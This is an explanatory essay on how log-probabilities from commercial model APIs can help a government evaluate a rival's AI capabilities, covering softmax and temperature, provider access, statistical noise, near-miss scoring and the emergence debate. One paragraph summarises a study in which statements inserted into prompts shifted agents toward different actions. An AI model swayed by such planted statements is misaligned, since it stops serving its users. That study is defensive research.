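# Token probabilities as evidence about a rival's AI model

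## What token probabilities are and what a server can hand over

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or part of a word, and the vocabulary is fixed, typically at around a hundred thousand tokens. Most chat products discard nearly all of the probabilities and show the user one token at a time. A server can also return the probabilities with the text, and developers have used them for years to debug applications and to gauge a model's confidence in an answer.

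Token probabilities also interest governments that want to estimate what another country's model can do. The evaluator (here, the party estimating the capabilities of a model it does not own) often has no copy of the model, so it sends prompts to a server that the rival controls. The evaluator can set and mark an exam using only the text that the server returns. Probabilities can add to that, but how much they add depends on which ones the server returns and whether they are the model's real probabilities. A later section covers false reports.

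### From a prompt to a probability

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Software cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number. The model's weights, billions of values that training has fixed, turn those numbers into a list of raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number and means little by itself. The softmax function converts the whole list into probabilities:

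$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a number the server's operator picks. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, Paris, Lyon and Rome, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A temperature of 2 halves the logits and flattens the probabilities to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and sharpens the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The order of the tokens stays the same, but as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of Paris approaches 1. In that limit the server always emits the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

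At $T = 1$, the server draws a random number between 0 and 1. It emits Paris if the number is below 0.665, Lyon if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and Rome if it is higher. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the result.

APIs, the interfaces through which programs talk to a server, usually return the natural logarithm of each probability, the log-probability or logprob. In the example these are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them are exactly the gaps between the logits, and the formula shows why:

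$$\log p_i = \frac{z_i}{T} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

The last term is the same for every token, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would produce the same three log-probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, and the constant can't be recovered from the output. This loss is harmless because the constant doesn't affect what the model writes. An unknown temperature is a worse problem because it divides all the gaps by $T$. A reported gap of 1 could come from a logit gap of 1 at $T = 1$ or a gap of 2 at $T = 2$. A tempered report is a set of numbers that a server has flattened or sharpened in this way without disclosing it.

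For an answer of several tokens the chain rule applies. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the parts, each computed with the earlier parts already in place, and in logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.665, 0.9 and 0.5, its log-probability is −1.21 and its probability is about 0.30. This is the probability of one exact string. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, so the probability of a correct answer is the sum over all the strings a grader would accept.

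Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, make this harder. The log-probability of the final answer depends on the working that happens to precede it. Once the text already contains "so it must be Paris", the token Paris is close to certain, however shaky the route there. The quantity an evaluator wants is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r),$$

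a sum over every chain of reasoning $r$ that the model could have written. Nobody can enumerate those, so an evaluator has to sample some of them and average.

The model probability is what the weights compute, the served probability is the rate at which the server emits a token, and the reported probability is the number in the response. These can differ even when the operator is honest. Many servers use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a share $p$ of the probability. With $p = 0.9$ in the example, Paris and Lyon cover 0.910, so Rome drops out and the served probabilities become 0.731, 0.269 and 0. A server that computes its log-probabilities before this cut still reports 0.090 for Rome, which it never emits. According to its reference page for developers, *Chat Completions API*, the Chinese company DeepSeek fixes top-p at 0.95 for its V4 Pro model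 when a user combines thinking mode with tool calling. The page does not specify whether the reported numbers come from before or after the cut.

### What each form of access lets an evaluator compute

| Form of access | What the server returns | What an evaluator can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The emitted tokens | How often an answer turns up over repeated runs |
| Emitted token | The log-probability of each token it emits | The probability of the exact text that came out |
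| Top-k | The log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position | The probability of likely alternatives, such as the letters in a multiple-choice question |
| Full vocabulary | A log-probability for every token | Any candidate's probability at that position, and the distribution at any other temperature |
| Scoring a supplied text | The log-probability of each token in a text the evaluator wrote | The probability of a reference answer; the loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token |

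Top-k access reveals much more than the emitted token's log-probability alone. An evaluator who sees Lyon emitted with a log-probability of −1.41 learns that all the other tokens share the remaining 0.755 of the probability, but not how it is divided among them. Top-k access shows the main competitors and also limits how probable the hidden tokens can be. A token outside the top 20 can be no more probable than the twentieth, and its probability can't exceed what remains after subtracting the top 20's total from 1. These limits are useful for common answers and nearly useless for rare ones.

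Top-k limits can also distort loss calculations. DeepSeek writes −9999.0 in place of the log-probability of any token outside the top 20. One such entry in an average over 1,000 tokens adds about 10 to the loss, which makes perplexity, the exponential of the loss, about 22,000 times too high.

Scoring a supplied text comes last because it lets the evaluator choose which tokens get a probability, a choice otherwise determined by the model's own output. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method on models with public weights. They fixed a target string, such as the name of the correct tool, and computed the probability of each of its tokens. Then they added a statement to the prompt that pointed to a different action. The target's score (a sum of log-odds) fell by 2.08 when the statement carried a trusted label and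 by 1.10 when it carried an untrusted one. The models' actions differed between the two versions in only 5.4% of cases, so someone reading only the text would have missed most of the effect. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Liao and colleagues had to use a forced-choice question instead, which separated high scores from low ones only for GPT-4o-mini.

A customer who can fix the beginning of the model's answer has a slow workaround. They can supply the first token of a text, read the probability of the second, then supply both to read the probability of the third, and so on, with one request per token. DeepSeek offers this kind of prefix as a beta feature, and in thinking mode it also accepts supplied reasoning. If the server returns only the twenty most likely tokens at each position, the method should work as long as the next token of the text is always among them.

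What the probabilities mean also depends on whether the server runs a base model or a post-trained one. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, so its probabilities forecast how a document will continue. Post-training, such as reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, adjusts the same weights to produce an assistant, and the probabilities then describe what that assistant would write. Loss on a newspaper article is a natural measure for a base model, but for a post-trained model it partly reflects how far post-training has moved the model away from newspaper prose. Exam performance is more naturally measured on the post-trained model, because that is the one people will use. Customers of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's chat endpoints can rarely choose between the two, since these endpoints take a list of conversation messages, which is the format of a post-trained model.

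### What commercial APIs return

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists which log-probabilities eleven providers returned in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens. Anyscale, Hugging Face and Google's Vertex AI returned the top 5, and Together.ai and Cohere returned only the emitted token's. AWS Bedrock, Nebius AI, Mistral and Anthropic returned none. No provider covered the full vocabulary. Some APIs let a customer add a bias to a chosen token's logit, which can bring a hidden token into the returned list. Researchers used this to reconstruct full distributions, and Cai and colleagues report that several major providers then removed or restricted the feature.

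Since then, access to log-probabilities from the strongest American models has narrowed further. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, as it stood in October 2026, still lets a customer request up to 20 alternatives per position, for output tokens only. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to drop the log-probability settings whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in that guide, always reason. An evaluator can get log-probabilities from the weaker GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only with reasoning switched off, which is their weakest setting. Documentation is also not always reliable. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.2 returned the emitted token's log-probability but that requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error.

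In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, later got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. According to the reply on Google's forum, the 3.X models no longer return them, and this is intended. Google's newer Interactions API also omits them, by design according to the reply to LossFunctionary's *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. Since September 2026, Google has limited access to the 2.5 models to people who had already used them. New users of the Gemini API therefore probably can't get log-probabilities unless Gemini 4 restored them, and Google's migration guide for Gemini 4 doesn't mention the feature.

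Providers have also restricted control over sampling, which affects even an evaluator who only counts answers. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any temperature that a customer sets. An unsupported penalty setting triggers an error, but a request with $T = 1$ runs without one, at a temperature the customer does not know.

DeepSeek now offers more than either company. According to its November 2026 reference page, the API still provides log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, and the response format includes log-probabilities for the reasoning text as well as the answer. Temperature has no effect in thinking mode, but according to the published documentation, an American evaluator can still learn more from DeepSeek's API than a Chinese evaluator can from OpenAI's best GPT-6 models.

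### Whose machine runs the model

An evaluator is in the strongest position when the rival has published the weights. It can download them and run the model on its own machines, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did in its evaluations of DeepSeek's models. The evaluator then has every form of access in the table without needing anyone's permission, and it doesn't have to rely on a foreign server for the numbers. Alibaba and Moonshot, two other Chinese developers, have also published weights for many of their Qwen and Kimi models, so the terms of the companies' APIs matter less for those versions. But developers choose which models to publish, and may keep their best ones private.

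An evaluator using a foreign company's commercial API gets only the fields offered to customers. The company can withdraw a field without notice, which can abruptly end any series of measurements that relies on it. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that log-probabilities worked until that day, when the server began returning a message that the model did not support them.

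Two governments could instead agree on an interface for inspection. They could require the scoring of supplied texts, access to the base model as well as the post-trained one, a fixed temperature, and log-probabilities from before any top-p cut. Each requirement would remove an ambiguity described above. But the rival would still run the machine, so the agreement would not guarantee that the numbers are genuine. The nearest existing practice is the limited access that AI companies grant to outside evaluators before a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safety organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

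That paper sorts access to a model into three classes common in the audit literature. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and Charnock and colleagues give log-probabilities as an example. White-box access covers everything, including activations (the intermediate values inside the network), gradients and the right to train the model further. They combine these classes with how much background information a company discloses to get three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Log-probabilities fall under AL2, which they equate with "the state of the art".

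Their executive summary, however, lists logits among the white-box features. At a known temperature, full-vocabulary log-probabilities determine the logits up to a constant that doesn't affect the output, so there seems to be little reason to class one as grey-box and the other as white-box. The line probably belongs between top-k and the full vocabulary, since the complete list exposes far more and can help an outsider work out the model's size. Even the more limited grey-box access is less unusual than the label AL2 suggests. In March 2025 any paying OpenAI customer could get the top 20 log-probabilities, and DeepSeek customers still can, but an outside evaluator would now have to negotiate to get them for GPT-6 Astra.

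## How probabilities cut the cost of measuring a capability

Suppose a rival's model answers a certain multiple-choice question correctly 60% of the time, and an evaluator wants to measure that rate. If the server returns only text, each request gives the evaluator one answer, which is either right or wrong. The estimated rate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 15 percentage points after ten requests and about 5 after a hundred. But if the server reports a log-probability of −0.51 for the correct letter, one request is enough, because $e^{-0.51}$ is 0.60.

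The shortcut works only if the prompt makes the model answer with its first token and the reported probability matches how often the service actually produces that token. We assume the second condition holds from here on.

### The two sources of noise in a score

A capability estimate rests on many questions, and here the gain is smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that could have been asked. The score then varies for two reasons. Another draw might contain harder questions, and the model might answer the same question differently on another try. If the model's success rate on question $i$ is $p_i$, and it answers each of $n$ questions once, the variance of its average score is

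$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the spread between questions and the second is the average randomness within a question. Reading $p_i$ from the server removes the second term but leaves the first unchanged, because an evaluator with exact success rates on 500 questions must still estimate the success rates on the questions it didn't ask.

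Suppose a test has 500 questions, with a mean success rate of 0.6 and a between-question variance of 0.08. A right-or-wrong score with mean 0.6 has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so randomness within questions accounts for the other 0.16. Sampling one answer per question gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.24/500}$, or 2.2 points. Using the probability of a correct answer to each question removes the within-question variance, which reduces the standard error to $\sqrt{0.08/500}$, or 1.3 points.

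| Method | Questions | Requests | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer each | 500 | 500 | 2.2 |
| Four sampled answers each | 500 | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| Ten sampled answers each | 500 | 5,000 | 1.4 |
| One sampled answer each | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.3 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 500 | 500 | 1.3 |

Using probabilities therefore helps as much here as tripling the number of questions. For an evaluator testing a rival's model, questions may be scarcer than requests, because experts have to write the hard ones and the rival's developers can read and train on any question sent to their server.

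Miller recommends using next-token probabilities when the model can answer without a chain of reasoning. Otherwise, he recommends sampling enough answers per question that variance within questions adds little to the variance of the overall score compared with variance between questions.

The factor of three depends on the numbers in the example. Probabilities help most when the model sometimes gets a question right and sometimes gets it wrong. If its success rate were exactly 0.6 on every question, all the noise would be within questions, and probabilities would remove all of it. There would be no such noise to remove if the model always got some questions right and always got the others wrong.

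The choice of questions also doesn't always matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where only performance on that list is of interest. Two governments could agree on such a list of tasks, and probabilities would then give the score with no sampling error.

### Noise that probabilities leave in place

Probabilities don't reduce the between-question term, which can be larger than it looks. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to miss them all. Miller recalculated the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and found it three times larger once he allowed for this grouping.

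Prompt wording also adds variance. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the variance due to test items, prompt variants and repeated runs, all of which shrink with averaging. Probabilities remove only the part due to repeated runs, but they also free up requests. An evaluator with a budget of 5,000 requests could ask each of the 500 questions in ten different wordings instead of repeating one wording ten times.

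The reported probabilities can vary from one run to the next. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo returned different log-probabilities for identical queries, even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Repeating a query a few times would show how much the probabilities vary on a given server.

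Miller warns against greedy decoding as an alternative, even though it removes the randomness within questions. He considers true/false questions on which the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding rounds each rate to 0 or 1, which triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of one sampled answer per question, so greedy decoding doesn't reduce the total. If the rates run from 1/3 to 1 instead, greedy decoding raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator measures a different quantity.

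### Comparing a rival's model with one at home

A government will often want to know whether the rival's model is better than its own. The evaluator can give both models the same questions and subtract their scores question by question. This cancels part of the between-question spread, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The randomness in each model's answers to a given question doesn't cancel, so removing it matters more in a comparison than for a single score.

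Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference of $\delta$ with 80% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' success rates, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each model's within-question randomness. In Miller's example, each model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. That makes $\omega^2$ equal to 1/12 (Miller puts it at 1/9, an arithmetic slip). With probabilities from both models, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 730 questions. With one sampled answer per question from each model, both $\sigma^2$ terms are 1/6 and the number rises to about 3,600. The realistic case lies between these, because an evaluator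 can get probabilities from its own model whatever the rival does. If only the rival's answers are sampled, the test needs about 2,200 questions, so access to the rival's probabilities reduces the number of questions by a factor of 3.

Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that in most paired comparisons, sampling answers added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the question part of the standard error was typically less than half the sampling part. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models with one answer per problem have to differ by about 8 points before the difference is statistically significant. Averaging over many answers per problem lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Wang got these reductions by sampling repeatedly. Both benchmarks require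 worked solutions or code, where the probability of a single token can't replace the samples, so the results show how much noise there is to remove but not that log-probabilities can remove it.

A further difficulty is that one server may return probabilities while another returns only text, as with DeepSeek's API and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. Takayama and Shimizu put both kinds of record on one scale using item response theory, a method from human testing. In their model the expected score of model $i$ on question $j$ is

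$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.702\,a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the question's difficulty and $a_j$ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A probability enters the calculation as a fractional score and a sampled answer as 0 or 1. In simulations, adding models with probabilities pinned down the questions' parameters more efficiently than adding models with right-or-wrong records. Adding right-or-wrong records to an already precise set of probabilities could even make the estimates worse, because the method gives every observation the same weight.

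It also assumes that both kinds of record have the same expected value. Takayama and Shimizu warn that a token probability under one prompt may not equal a reasoning model's success rate under another. When they combined two public leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they found that estimated ability shifted systematically between the two testing procedures. An evaluator could easily mistake such a shift for a gap between countries.

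Adaptive testing is another way to use fewer questions. It chooses each question by how informative it should be about the model being tested. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), one such method cut the number of questions by up to 90%, and another extends adaptive tests to continuous scores, which could include probabilities. These methods typically need a bank of questions whose difficulty is already known from other models. Such a bank is feasible for a standard exam but may not exist for a new test of a dangerous capability.

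### What continuous scores did in practice

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the broader idea of replacing right-or-wrong marks with a continuous score on 30 benchmarks. They used bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the variation in one model's score between checkpoints (saved copies) near the end of training. Each was divided by the mean score.

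For models with a billion parameters, the continuous score raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. On the average of all 30 benchmarks, the ratio rose from 10.0 to 31.5. Heineman and colleagues also used small models to predict which training data would produce the better large model, and the continuous score made these predictions more accurate on 90% of the benchmarks. When they extrapolated from small models to the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, the error fell on 73.3% of benchmarks but rose on some others, including SQuAD, a reading test, where it went from 7.6% to 27.8%.

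An evaluator can't convert these ratios into a number of questions saved, because someone testing a finished model has no checkpoints to compare, and noise between checkpoints differs from the sampling noise in Miller's formula. Much of the improvement probably comes from partial credit, since the small models hardly ever solved the harder tasks outright. Still, the results are good evidence that right-or-wrong marking discards information that separates models. To use this score, an evaluator needs either a server that scores supplied text or the slow token-by-token workaround.

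### Models that reason before answering

This is simplest for a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model's success rate is an average over chains of thought, so the evaluator samples a chain and then reads the probability of the correct answer at its end. If the answer is a single letter, a server that returns top-k log-probabilities includes this probability in its ordinary response, usually at no extra cost.

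Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, used the same quantity to train models. They had the model write a chain of reasoning, appended the reference answer and rewarded the chain with the probability of that answer. They proved that this gives a training signal with the same average as marking sampled answers, and equal or lower variance. The argument, which statisticians call Rao-Blackwellization, also applies to test scores. The result is exact only if the correct answer has a single wording. If the reference answer is 8/5, a model that prefers to write 1.6 would get too little credit. Zhou and colleagues also had to choose carefully where to cut the chain, because appending different text can change how the characters at the join are divided into tokens.

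How much variance this removes depends on the chains. Let $q_r$ be the probability of the correct answer after chain $r$, and $p$ the average of $q_r$ over chains. The randomness within one question then splits again:

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[q_r(1-q_r)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_r(q_r)$$

Reading $q_r$ removes the first part, which comes from sampling the answer once the chain is complete, but not the second, which comes from sampling the chain.

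Suppose half the chains end with a probability of 0.7 for the correct answer and half with 0.3. The average is 0.5, so a sampled answer has a variance of 0.25. The after-chain probability is always 0.2 from the average, so its variance is only 0.04, about a sixth as much, and 16 chains give as precise an estimate as 100 sampled answers. If the chains instead end at 0.98 or 0.02, the average is still 0.5, but the after-chain probability has a variance of 0.48², or 0.23. That is a reduction of only 8%, and the evaluator needs 92 chains to match 100 sampled answers. The reduction is small because the chain has nearly settled the answer by the time the model states it, so the final probability mostly repeats what the text already shows.

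If these proportions held across the 500 questions above, with one chain each, the standard error would fall from 2.2 points to 1.5 in the first case and to 2.1 in the second.

Real models look more like the second case. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, ran seven models on MMLU, with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the probability of the chosen option tended to be closer to 1, and the shift was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. In one example, a model reasoned coherently but mistakenly to a wrong option and gave it a probability of 94%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old, and the prompt required only three steps of reasoning. Current models reason at much greater length, which probably pushes the probability at least as close to 1, though Fu and colleagues didn't test that.

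One could read the probability earlier, before the chain reaches an answer. *STEP* (2026) does this by appending a short request for the answer after each step of a finished chain, and running the model once each time to get the probability of each candidate. The method was designed to predict whether an answer is correct. The early readings would be a biased measure of capability, because the model is forced to answer before it has finished thinking. On a hard problem, the correct answer might have a low probability halfway through a chain that goes on to reach it.

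### Long agent tasks

Probabilities reduce the cost of measurement least when the model works as an agent, taking many actions with software tools to complete a task. Such tasks often have no reference answer whose probability could be read. For example, a programming agent succeeds if its changes pass a set of tests, and many different changes might pass. The outcome also depends on the tools' responses, which the model's token probabilities don't cover.

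Most of the randomness also enters early. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different strategies. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. The probability of the last token in either run would not have helped predict the other. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several complete runs per task, though a single run can take hours.

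The probabilities inside a chain may recover some of the loss. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts with a function that predicts the final score from any unfinished text. Suppose the model's next word is "add" with probability 0.6 or "multiply" with probability 0.4, and the predicted success rates are 0.8 and 0.2. Ordinary sampling follows one branch and ignores the other. The paper's method averages the two predictions, weighted by their probabilities, to get 0.56. It then does the same at each later token, which corrects for errors in the predictions. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, and perfect predictions would remove the variance.

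The gains were largest for quantities that build up token by token, such as losses, where one sample could replace up to 17 ordinary ones. For a yes-or-no outcome that depends on the whole text (whether a detector would find a hidden watermark), the median reduction in variance was 36%, equivalent to taking about 1.6 times as many samples. For rare events, the reduction was 12%, compared with a method already more efficient than plain sampling. The success of a long proof or a software repair is probably harder to predict from a fragment than the presence of a watermark. The method also needs the probabilities of the alternatives at every position, including inside the reasoning, so it can't be used on GPT-6 Astra.

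## Scoring near-misses instead of counting right answers

Token probabilities help estimate how often a model is right, and they can also distinguish between models that fail. Suppose two models get the same question wrong. The first gave the right answer a probability of 0.40 and a wrong answer 0.50, while the second gave the right answer only 0.002. Both score zero if answers are marked only right or wrong, but the first failure is a near-miss, meaning that the model gave the right answer substantial probability even though it answered wrongly.

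The table compares three scores that give credit for near-misses on a four-option question. The margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer.

| Right answer | Best wrong answer | Mark under greedy decoding | Log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | −0.92 | +0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0 | −3.91 | −3.86 |
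| 0.002 | 0.95 | 0 | −6.21 | −6.16 |

The probability is the easiest score to interpret, because it is how often the model would answer correctly if the server sampled at $T = 1$. But it barely changes when a model improves on hard questions. A tenfold improvement from 0.002 to 0.02 adds only 0.018 to the score. The log-probability rises by 2.30, the same as for an improvement from 0.04 to 0.40. The log-probability is therefore more sensitive to a capability that a model mostly lacks, but a few questions with tiny probabilities can dominate its average.

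The margin is positive when the right answer is more probable than every wrong one, so its sign shows whether greedy decoding would pick the right answer, and its size shows how far the model is from switching. For one-token answers, an undisclosed temperature rescales the margin but can't change its sign.

Both logarithmic scores can also rise when a model has learned nothing about the answers. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random, assigns it a probability of 0.97, and assigns the others 0.01 each. Its average log-probability for the right answer is −3.46. If a later version assigns every option 0.25, the average improves to −1.39, although the model still doesn't favor the right option. The average probability of the right answer is 0.25 in both cases, so an evaluator should check it before treating a better log score as progress.

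Partial credit rewards the steps a model completed, whereas a near-miss score rewards the probability it gave to a right answer it didn't choose. If an agent finishes three of a task's five stages, a grader can award 60% from the transcript alone. An agent might complete four stages but give almost no probability to the action that would complete the fifth. Another might go wrong at the first stage despite giving the right action a probability of 0.4.

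### How exact marking hides steady improvement

All-or-nothing marking penalizes long answers most. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The whole answer is right 3% of the time at 0.5 per token, 17% at 0.7, and 59% at 0.9. The per-token probability rises in equal steps, but the score starts near zero and then climbs steeply. On a test of 20 such questions, a model at 0.5 per token would score zero more often than not.

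The log probability of the whole answer is five times the log probability of one token, so it rises from −3.47 to −1.78 to −0.53. An evaluator can read this quantity from a server that scores supplied text, whether or not the tokens are independent.

The same arithmetic applies to forms with several fields, as *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows.

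### The dispute over sudden abilities

This arithmetic is central to a long argument about whether new abilities arrive without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, an evaluator who tests only for success may learn of one too late to prepare.

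Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the marking. They assumed that loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters $N$, which gives an approximate accuracy on a $k$-token answer of

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \exp\!\big(-k\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\big),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. For large $k$ the curve stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply, although nothing sudden happens to the model.

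"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Exact accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance (the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to reach the right answer), performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that the small models, which had seemed to score zero, were right more often than chance. Edit distance needs only the output text, so an evaluator could repeat this scoring on a server that returns no probabilities.

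Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities previously identified there appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in small image networks that improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures. Counting only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff made the networks seem to acquire the ability suddenly.

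Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can't have them. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepted that metrics matter but replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is little use. Wei also pointed to a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where even the loss had a large kink. The more important objection for an evaluator is that a smooth score is valuable if it predicts when the exact score will rise, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

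*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence for real jumps. The team trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight of these, performance improved from the start as training loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold also appeared when the team measured the probability of the correct choice.

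The Brier score improved before the threshold, but that may not have been progress. The blind guesser described above can cut its Brier score from 1.44 to 0.75 (lower is better) just by spreading probability evenly over the four options. I therefore give more weight to the probability of the correct choice, which stayed flat before the threshold. This means an evaluator who finds no near-misses can't rule out that the next model will have the capability.

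Even where the log-probability improves smoothly, exam scores can be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied why, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They started with the log-probability of the right answer, converted it to a probability, rescaled it so that the listed options added up to 1, and then marked the top option right or wrong. At each stage they measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, which consists of grade-school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the start but for only 40% after the rescaling. Marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlation further.

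The wrong options cause the problem. The first two rows of the table above have the same probability for the right answer, 0.40, but get opposite marks because the remaining probability is spread out in one and mostly on a single wrong option in the other. As models grow, probability shifts among the wrong options, and these shifts don't cancel out over many questions. The Brier score didn't solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong options. An evaluator can measure the margin of a rival's current model, but to forecast the next model's exam score, they would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

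Later work has partly supplied the prediction that Wei found missing. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) used models with a billion parameters to predict the benchmark scores of models with 13 and 32 billion. The small models' accuracy was useless for this. On MATH500 it was noisy and sloped the wrong way. Koh and colleagues instead had a frontier model write out its reasoning for each problem and measured the probability the small model assigned to that text. They weighted each token by the probability the frontier model had given it, so that a step such as "sum modulo 9" would count for more than a line break. The resulting score predicted the large models' results at amounts of training data left out of the fit, with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

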